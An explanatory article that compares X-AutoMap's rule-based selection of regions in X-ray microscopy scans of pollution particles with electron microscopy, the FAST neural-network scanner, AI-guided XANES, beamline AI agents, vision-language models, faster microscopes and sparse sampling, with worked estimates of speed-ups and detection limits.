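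4. **Test the dose.** Experiments in artificial lung fluid would show how much iron dissolves and how many reactive molecules form.
5. **Test living cells and animals.** One group would receive the brake particles and another the same mass of a different particle.
6. **Study people.** The team would compare groups whose total PM2.5 is similar but whose exposure to brake particles differs.

The last step is probably the hardest, because people who breathe more brake dust usually live near busy roads, where they also breathe more exhaust and hear more noise. Separating the health effects of these exposures requires years of records on thousands of people, whereas X-AutoMap's published test covered one small square of one sample.

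### Automated electron microscopy

Electron microscopes already do some of this work on larger numbers of particles. In SEM-EDS (scanning electron microscopy with energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy), an electron beam images a particle and makes its atoms emit X-rays that identify the elements. Software can find each particle, record its size and shape, and measure its spectrum. In *Chemical Characterization of Outdoor and Subway Fine (PM2.5–1.0) and Coarse (PM10–2.5) Particulate*, researchers in Seoul used such a system to study outdoor and subway air.

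Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Source Apportionment of Atmospheric Particles*, added machine learning to trace particles to their sources by shape, size and chemistry. On simulated data with known answers, the average error was 0.60 percent for the number of particles from each source and 1.97 percent for their mass. Real air is likely to be harder to analyze, because it can contain sources the program was not trained on. The team also used the method to trace iron-bearing particles in a Chinese steel city.

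The table compares typical values for SEM-EDS, assuming about five seconds per particle, with those from X-AutoMap's test on city air. The X-AutoMap rate is based on press reports of about 500 particles in 10 hours.

| | Automated SEM-EDS | X-AutoMap |
|---|---|---|
| Particles an hour | about 700 | about 50 |
| Faintest element it can detect | about 0.1% of a particle's mass | considerably less for metals such as iron |
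| Detail in elemental maps | up to about 1 micrometre | about 50 nanometres |
| Carbon and oxygen | yes, unless the mount contains them | no |
| Location | many ordinary laboratories | a synchrotron |

X-rays detect trace elements better than electrons do, because electrons create a strong background signal as they slow down inside a particle. A soil grain 1 micrometre wide with 0.1 percent iron, about the least that SEM-EDS can detect, contains roughly 15 million iron atoms. A fine scan covers the grain with about 300 points, or about 50,000 iron atoms a point. In the gallium tests at HXN, it took one second to detect 3,000 atoms. At 10 milliseconds a point, the detection limit would be about 30,000 atoms, so the iron should be just visible at single points. Adding the points together would reveal much fainter traces.

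Electrons also scatter inside a particle, so the elemental map is blurrier than the picture. Transmission electron microscopes, which send the beam through very thin samples, avoid most of this blurring. The Los Angeles team used one to resolve details of 1 to 5 nanometres and measure the iron's chemical state.

Zhao and colleagues point out that SEM-EDS suits physically and chemically stable particles. Ammonium nitrate, for instance, can evaporate in the microscope's vacuum.

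SEM-EDS is better for counting the kinds of metal and mineral particles on a filter, and it needs no beamtime. HXN is more useful for studying trace metals and how elements are arranged inside a particle. A team could count several thousand particles with an electron microscope and take a few dozen puzzling ones to the synchrotron. The counts would also show how common each type of puzzling particle was in the sample, which X-AutoMap's fine scans cannot show alone.

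## Other ways to cut scanning time: learned models, AI agents and faster microscopes

X-AutoMap saves time by following human-written rules to skip parts of a sample. Other laboratories let a trained model choose the measurements, let an AI agent operate the instrument, or speed up each measurement so that they have less need to be selective.

### Is X-AutoMap AI?

Whether X-AutoMap counts as artificial intelligence (AI) depends on the definition. In the narrow sense, AI means machine learning, in which software works from patterns it has found in data. X-AutoMap does not qualify under this definition, because it applies the same hand-written rules to every tile.

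In the broad sense, AI means any program that does work normally requiring human perception or judgement. That included the "expert systems" of the 1980s, which applied rules collected from specialists. X-AutoMap works in much the same way.

Deleon and colleagues plan to add machine learning that would find correlations between elements across large sets of scans and handle noise better, which would make X-AutoMap AI in both senses.

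### FAST: a neural network that picks the next point

*Demonstration of an AI-driven workflow for autonomous high-resolution scanning microscopy* (Kandel, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the Fast Autonomous Scanning Toolkit (FAST), from Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. FAST is AI in the narrow sense because it is built around a small neural network, a program that learns by adjusting numerical weights until its outputs match known examples. The network predicts which unmeasured points would most improve the image.

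1. The microscope measures 1 percent of the points, scattered across the whole area.
2. The program estimates the rest of the image from the nearest measured values.
3. For each unmeasured point, it calculates six numbers. They describe how steeply the estimated image changes there, how much the estimate differs from nearby measurements, and how close and dense those measurements are.
4. The network converts the six numbers into a score, the predicted improvement from measuring that point.
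5. The program takes the 50 points with the highest scores, works out a short route between them and sends it to the microscope.
6. The new measurements update the image, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

Improvement here means a fall in the squared error of the image. Suppose five pixels in a row have true values of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and the microscope has measured the first, third and fifth. Estimating each missing pixel as the average of its two neighbours gives 0 for the second, which is correct, and 5 for the fourth, which is 5 too low, so the squared error is 25. Measuring the fourth pixel would remove this error, but measuring the second would not reduce it.

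The network has to predict the improvement because nobody knows the true values during an experiment. Kandel and colleagues trained it on a single photograph of a cameraman, a standard test picture in image processing. They hid some of the pixels, calculated how much revealing each one would improve the estimate, and taught the network to predict that figure. The photograph is unrelated to microscopy, but like most images it contains edges and smooth areas.

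#### The test on a thin film

The team tried FAST at the Advanced Photon Source, Argonne's synchrotron, on a thin film of tungsten diselenide with air bubbles trapped underneath. A full scan of the 20-by-4-micrometre area had 8,000 points. FAST began to concentrate its measurements on the edges of the bubbles within the first 5 percent of the points. After 20 percent, its image showed all the major features of the full scan. A bubble in one corner did not appear until between 15 and 20 percent, because none of the early points had landed near it.

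Argonne National Laboratory's *AI Drives Autonomous Scanning Microscopy* gives the scan time as 40 minutes instead of 200, but in the paper, Kandel and colleagues report saving about 80 minutes, or 65 percent. That implies a full scan of roughly two hours and a speed-up of just under threefold.

The mismatch may come from when the run ended. The image had settled by 20 percent coverage, but the team continued to about 35 percent to confirm this. At 42 or 43 seconds per batch of 50 points, measuring 35 percent takes 40 minutes. Someone may have paired that time with the 20 percent figure and multiplied by five to get 200 minutes. Stopping at 20 percent would have taken about 23 minutes, for a speed-up close to five.

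#### FAST on a pollution filter

Air pollution would be a harder test for FAST. X-AutoMap's city air sample has 16 million possible points at 50-nanometre steps. If FAST started with 1 percent of them, it would measure 160,000 points, the same number as X-AutoMap's coarse scan, and would begin with about the same chance of overlooking a tiny particle. Kandel and colleagues warn that isolated features smaller than the gaps between the starting points are especially likely to be missed until late in a run. They also found FAST less effective at resolving faint features beside bright ones.

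Speed is another obstacle. In the thin-film test, FAST needed 0.15 seconds to choose the next 50 points, which hardly mattered because the detector spent half a second on each point. One X-AutoMap tile has 250,000 fine points, 31 times as many as the thin-film scan. If the decision time grew in proportion, FAST would need nearly 5 seconds to choose 50 points that HXN could measure in half a second. Bigger batches and faster processors would help. Argonne National Laboratory's *Autonomous X-ray Characterization* lists graphics processors and fluorescence scans among the group's plans.

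The two programs also have different purposes. FAST is meant to reproduce one whole image, so it would measure the edges of a soil grain just as closely as those of a steel fragment. X-AutoMap lets researchers leave out the soil if it doesn't interest them.

### Choosing energies instead of places

Argonne has applied a similar idea to XANES, which reveals an element's chemical state by measuring its absorption at many X-ray energies. *Faster, smarter X‑ray spectroscopy with AI* (2026), a March announcement of the work, reports up to 80 percent fewer measurements with no loss of accuracy. Its headline refers to a fivefold speed-up.

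The method comes from *Demonstration of an AI-driven workflow for dynamic x-ray spectroscopy* (Du, Wolfman and colleagues, 2025). It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that draws a smooth curve through the measured points and estimates the uncertainty everywhere else, which grows with distance from the nearest measurement.

After measuring 10 or 20 starting points, the program scores every remaining energy and measures the highest-scoring one. An energy scores highly if the curve there is uncertain, steep or sharply bent, or if a blend of two reference spectra fits it badly. The program lowers the scores in the flat stretch before the absorption jump, where there is usually little to see. The program doesn't need a library of past experiments, but people wrote its scoring formula and set the weights.

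The simulations used spectra that researchers had already measured in full. The table gives the number of points needed for an accurate curve in each simulation, and the number used in a live experiment.

| Sample | Points with the program | Points in a conventional scan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor (simulation) | 34 | 218 | 15.6% |
| Battery material (simulation) | 40 | 141 | 28.4% |
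| Platinum catalyst (simulation) | 40 | 238 | 16.8% |
| Battery electrode (live) | 60 | about 501 | 12.0% |

Part of the saving comes from conventional scans taking more measurements than they need. For the superconductor, evenly spread points reached the same accuracy after about 65 measurements, less than a third of the conventional number, and the program needed roughly half as many as that. The program made a much bigger difference for the platinum catalyst, whose spectrum has a tall, narrow peak. Evenly spread points still gave a poor curve after 70 measurements, whereas the program placed a point at the top of the peak after five choices.

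In the live experiment, the program took an average of 180 seconds per spectrum. Du and colleagues estimate that a conventional scan would have taken 775 seconds, or 4.3 times as long. The program measured fewer than an eighth as many points, but the time fell by less because the program has to compute each new energy, and the device that selects the energy has to jump back and forth instead of sweeping steadily upwards.

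The program also needed two conventional reference scans of about 10 minutes each. With those included, the eight spectra took about 45 minutes, compared with 103 minutes for eight conventional scans. In a longer series, the reference scans would take up a smaller share of the time. The evidence for accuracy comes mainly from the simulations, because the electrode was changing as it discharged and nobody could do a full scan of the same moment for comparison.

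Mapping 500 pollution particles at 10 energies instead of 50 would cut the time from about 20 days to four. But Du and colleagues measured one spectrum for a whole sample, and a map needs enough energies to suit every particle in it. *Reducing acquisition time and radiation damage* (2026) addresses mapping, using data from the hard X-ray nanoprobe at Diamond Light Source, the British synchrotron. The test sample was a mixture of hematite and magnetite, two iron oxides that also occur in Los Angeles air.

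### Fixed rules and learned choices

Du and colleagues raise the common worry that nobody can be sure a model trained on past experiments will work on a new sample, because its reasoning is hard to inspect. Kandel and colleagues partly avoid this problem by training on a picture unrelated to any sample, which slightly reduces performance.

| | X-AutoMap | FAST | AI-guided XANES |
|---|---|---|---|
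| What it needs beforehand | Rules and thresholds that suit the sample | A network trained once, on one photograph | Two reference spectra and a scoring formula |
| Can a person trace a choice? | Yes, to a rule or a threshold | Only to a score from the network | Yes, to the terms of the formula |
| How often it takes account of new data | Once a tile, after the coarse scan | Every 50 points | Every point |
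| Likely failure on an unfamiliar sample | Ignores particles that no rule describes | Overlooks small features between its starting points | Neglects a feature where the formula expects a flat curve |

The rules are the better choice when a researcher can say exactly what to look for and may later have to defend the selection. If a reviewer asks why a study contains so few soil particles, the researcher can point to the settings file. FAST suits a little-known sample if its features are large enough for the starting points to land on them.

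A learned model would probably help X-AutoMap most in finding the blobs. Trained on pairs of coarse and fine scans, it could predict which faint smudges are real particles, and the researcher's rules could still determine which of those to scan. Every X-AutoMap run produces such pairs, but only for the regions it selects. The training set would also need some fine scans of rejected regions, or the model would learn nothing about the particles that the program now misses.

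### Agents that take instructions in words

An AI agent is a program that uses a model, usually a language model, to choose a series of actions and carry them out with other software. A scientist can give it a goal in ordinary language instead of writing rules. Agents are still unusual in microscopy. *Self-Driving Scanning Probe Microscopy*, a July 2026 review by Narasimha, Bulanadi and colleagues, describes microscopy as mostly a sequence of steps that an operator directs.

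#### Finding a boundary on a chip

The Argonne agent, first reported on 5 October 2026, had to find the boundary between two regions of a semiconductor chip. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, researchers described the task in plain language, and three pieces of software then worked together.

- PtychoFM, an Argonne model, turned the X-ray data into images during the scan.
- Segment Anything Model 3, from Meta, outlined the features in each image.
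- The agent used the outlines to decide where the microscope should go next.

The images came from ptychography, which records how X-rays scatter from overlapping spots and computes a picture from the patterns. Tao Zhou, a beamline scientist on the project, told the non-destructive testing society ASNT that the technique gets around the limits of X-ray lenses by calculating detail finer than the beam.

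People set the goal, and the agent was designed to make routine adjustments alone but ask for help when the risk or uncertainty was high. In the Russian news report *ИИ впервые сел за пульт рентгеновского микроскопа*, Antipov (2026) writes that people are left with only the risky decisions for now.

The agent found the boundary. MoveTheNeedle.news notes that Argonne published no comparison with an experienced operator and no success rate across different chips, so the trial doesn't show how reliable the agent is or how much faster it is than an operator.

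#### SYNAPS-I at Brookhaven

The Argonne trial was part of SYNAPS-I, a project to bring AI into experiments at US X-ray and neutron facilities. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *SYNAPS-I* (2026) names Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's Advanced Light Source as the leader, with Argonne, Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and SLAC as partners. Meta reports that the project's image analysis relies on two of Meta's free models, Segment Anything Model 3 and DINOv3. Both were trained on large collections of images before they were applied to X-ray data.

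The project's first demonstration at Brookhaven used HXN, the same microscope as X-AutoMap, for a very similar job. The software analysed images as they arrived, chose interesting regions of a complex sample without human intervention, and had the microscope scan them at high resolution. Hanfei Yan, HXN's lead scientist, headed the team. MoveTheNeedle.news does not report how much time the selection saved, but it does report that software in a separate Brookhaven test reconstructed 200 ptychographic images a second.

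Daniel Allan, who leads data engineering at the synchrotron, says that conventional methods "cannot perform this task effectively and reliably". X-AutoMap uses conventional methods for a similar task, so his claim is too broad if it covers every sample. The claim is more convincing for computer chips, where features touch and repeat and brightness alone may not separate them. Thresholds are far more useful on a pollution filter because it is mostly empty.

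The two approaches could also work together. A model such as DINOv3 could outline the particles, and a rule such as Fe AND Ca NOT Si could choose among them.

#### Matching X-ray maps to ordinary images

Vision-language models accept both pictures and text. In *XRF-to-Optical Field-of-View Localization with Vision Language Models*, Yin, Paunesku and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models could find the area covered by an X-ray fluorescence map within a larger optical microscope image. Researchers need this match to connect the elements in a tissue sample with its anatomy.

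People did much of the preparation. They rotated the images to the same orientation, included three worked examples with each request and, in the easier version of the task, stated the size of the area. Experts also established the correct locations.

The team scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true boxes by the total area the two boxes cover. A perfect match scores 1. If the predicted box is the right size but half a box-width too far to one side, the overlap is half a box and the total area is one and a half boxes, so the score is 0.33. The table gives average scores when the size was known.

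| Method | Same tissue slice (5 pairs) | Neighbouring slices (9 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the centre | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Classical image matching | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Ask the vision-language model | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Model suggests several places, image comparison picks one | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Classical matching worked almost perfectly when both images showed the same slice and failed when they showed different slices. On neighbouring slices, the model alone did worse than always guessing the centre. Its suggestions became useful only when a fixed image comparison chose among them, and even then the uncertainty range was wide, from 0.14 to 0.58. The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the models' scores may already be out of date.

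#### Setting up the experiment

Agents may save time in parts of an experiment that X-AutoMap does not cover. Northeastern University's *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* describes an agent that worked with real equipment at SLAC, in California. It had to determine the orientation of a crystal, which normally takes a lot of beamtime before useful measurements can start. With broad initial guidance from researchers, the agent found the orientation and worked around an unexpected motor problem. The university gives no figure for time saved, but the agent used an off-the-shelf language model, so other laboratories would not have to train their own.

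SLAC also leads a larger effort. AZoM's *Agentic Frameworks Automate Battery Sample Imaging From Acquisition to Analysis* (2026) describes a plan by national laboratories, universities and companies for self-driving laboratories controlled by "Super Intelligence (SI) systems". US government agencies now use that term for all AI, so it does not indicate how capable these systems are.

An AI agent could make X-AutoMap easier to use without replacing its rules. A researcher might ask for brake dust, and the agent could propose a rule that combines iron and copper. It could then run the rule on the first few tiles and suggest a change if the rule found nothing. Researchers could still trace how particles were chosen, as long as the program saved each version of the rule.

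### Faster microscopes

A microscope that scanned everything quickly would reduce the need to choose what to scan. The Department of Energy reported in April 2026 that a new X-ray microscope at NSLS-II collects 1,250 points a second, about 20 times as many as the facility's current microscopes. It resolved details of about 6 nanometres in a flat image of a microelectronic sample and under 20 nanometres in three dimensions. The detector limits its speed, and a faster detector and a stronger beam could raise it to 10,000 points a second or more.

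X-AutoMap's fine scan collects 100 points a second. If each point took a tenth of the time, the uniform scan of the city air sample would take 4.4 hours instead of 44.4. That is less than half the 10 hours X-AutoMap takes now, and the scan would include every particle. With a microscope 4.4 times as fast, the uniform scan would take about as long as X-AutoMap does now.

A fairer comparison is between scanning with and without selection on the same faster microscope. The times in the table are based on X-AutoMap selecting 22 percent of the area and needing a minute per tile for the handover between coarse and fine scans. They are also based on the coarse scan speeding up by the same factor as the fine scan, and they exclude motor turns.

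| Time per fine point | Uniform scan | With selection | Speed-up from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds (now) | 44.4 hours | 11.1 hours | 4.0 times |
| 1 millisecond | 4.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 2.1 times |
| 0.3 milliseconds | 1.3 hours | 1.4 hours | none |
| 0.1 milliseconds | 27 minutes | 70 minutes | slower |

X-AutoMap saves time only if the microscope spends more than about 0.31 milliseconds on each point. Below that, the handovers take longer than the scanning they avoid. Cutting each handover to five seconds would lower the threshold to about 0.03 milliseconds, so X-AutoMap's software delays would matter much more with faster microscopes.

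The time motors take to turn at the end of each row would slow both methods. The uniform scan has 32,000 rows across its 64 tiles, so a half-second turn per row would add 4.4 hours, doubling the total time at 1 millisecond per point. Selection would not avoid these delays, because small targets need many short rows.

#### When selection would still pay

A shorter measurement collects fewer X-rays unless the beam gets brighter or the detector catches more of them. A point that gives 100 counts in 10 milliseconds gives 10 in 1 millisecond, and the uncertainty rises from 10 percent to 32 percent. Based on the gallium tests at HXN, the smallest detectable number of iron atoms would rise from roughly 30,000 to 95,000. A soil grain with 0.1 percent iron has about 50,000 iron atoms per point, so its iron could no longer be detected at single points.

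Selecting particles is therefore still useful for measuring trace metals. A team could scan the filter quickly, then spend a tenth of a second or more on each point of a few particles. Measuring the whole area at a tenth of a second per point would take 18 days.

X-AutoMap also reduces the X-ray dose to the sample. With the same beam, the parts of the filter that it surveys but does not select receive only 0.5 percent of the dose of a uniform scan. The extra dose may do little harm to a grain of iron oxide, but X-rays can break down organic material and change the chemical state of metals. Making the beam ten times brighter and each measurement ten times shorter leaves the dose at each point unchanged.

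A faster microscope does not reduce the amount of data. If each of the four parts of HXN's detector saved 4,096 two-byte numbers per point, the uniform scan would produce about 520 gigabytes and the selected regions about 115. One uniform scan is manageable, but a microscope that completed one every four or five hours would produce more than two terabytes a day, and fitting millions of spectra could become the new bottleneck.

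Once the hardware is available, a fast uniform scan would be better for common, metal-rich particles on a crowded filter. It produces unbiased counts, and researchers can apply any rule to the data afterwards.

### Measuring some points and filling in the rest

Sparse sampling measures only some of the points and estimates the rest by computer. FAST does this with a neural network, but simpler versions came earlier. Kourousias, Billè and colleagues tried several of these at Elettra, a synchrotron in Trieste, Italy (*Compressive Sensing for Dynamic XRF Scanning*, 2020).

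In one test, a person marked the interesting parts of a tiny sea shell on a quick preview. The microscope sampled those parts densely and the background sparsely, and software filled the gaps from neighbouring values. This took two hours instead of six and produced a similar map of silicon.

Another test varied the dwell time. The microscope spent one second at each point of a soybean root, or seven if the sodium signal passed a threshold. About 32 percent of the points qualified, and the scan took 43 percent of the time of a full seven-second scan. The sodium map was as clear as the full scan's along the cell walls, where the sodium was, but noisier elsewhere. This approach needs no second scan, so it would eliminate X-AutoMap's handover delay. However, HXN moves the sample steadily during a scan, so it would have to slow down in the middle of a row.

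Filling gaps works best when neighbouring points resemble each other, as they do inside a shell or a root. But a pollution particle may be smaller than the gap, and if the beam misses it, no calculation can recover it.

Random sampling at fine spacing could compete with X-AutoMap. Measuring a fifth of the 16 million points would take 8.9 hours, if the microscope could jump between them without delay. A beam 50 nanometres wide would touch a particle 100 nanometres across at about seven of the 16 million points, and the random scan would have about a 79 percent chance of measuring at least one of them. X-AutoMap's coarse scan has at best a 30 percent chance of hitting the same particle. But the random scan would measure only a fifth of the points on each particle, which is too few to show how elements are arranged inside the smallest ones, so it would suit counting particles better than studying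 their structure.

### Why the speed-ups cannot be ranked

| Method | Speed-up | Compared with | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-AutoMap | 4.4 | Calculated uniform scan | City air particles |
| FAST | just under 3 (5 according to Argonne) | Full scan | Thin film with bubbles |
| AI-guided XANES | 4.3 | Estimated conventional scan | Battery electrode |
| Sparse scan with a hand-drawn mask | 3 | Full scan | Sea shell |
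| New NSLS-II microscope | about 20 | Older microscopes | Microelectronics |

Each figure in this table depends on how much of the sample was empty and how wasteful the baseline was, so the figures don't show which of AI-guided XANES, FAST and X-AutoMap is best. The methods also produce different things. FAST produces a complete image that is partly estimated, X-AutoMap produces fully measured pieces with gaps between them, and AI-guided XANES produces a spectrum.

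Like a test of X-AutoMap against an expert, a fair comparison would need a complete scan of each sample to supply the correct answers and the same time limit for every method. It would also use the same question for every method, such as how many particles contain both iron and copper and how the two metals are arranged inside them. The samples should include a sparse filter, a crowded one and one with particles that none of the developers had seen. Besides counting missed and wrongly reported particles, the test could check how well each method measured the faint metals.

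The measured time should run from when the sample is ready until researchers can answer their question from the data. That would include reference scans, motor movement, computing, failed attempts and any time a person spent adjusting the settings. Time spent training a model could count separately, because a laboratory can spread it over many experiments.

The stored scans would be enough for a first test of X-AutoMap, FAST and sparse sampling. Agents and faster hardware would need live trials from the start, because stored data cannot reproduce a stuck motor or the weaker signal from a shorter measurement. An agent would need several trials per sample because it may make different choices each time it receives the same request.
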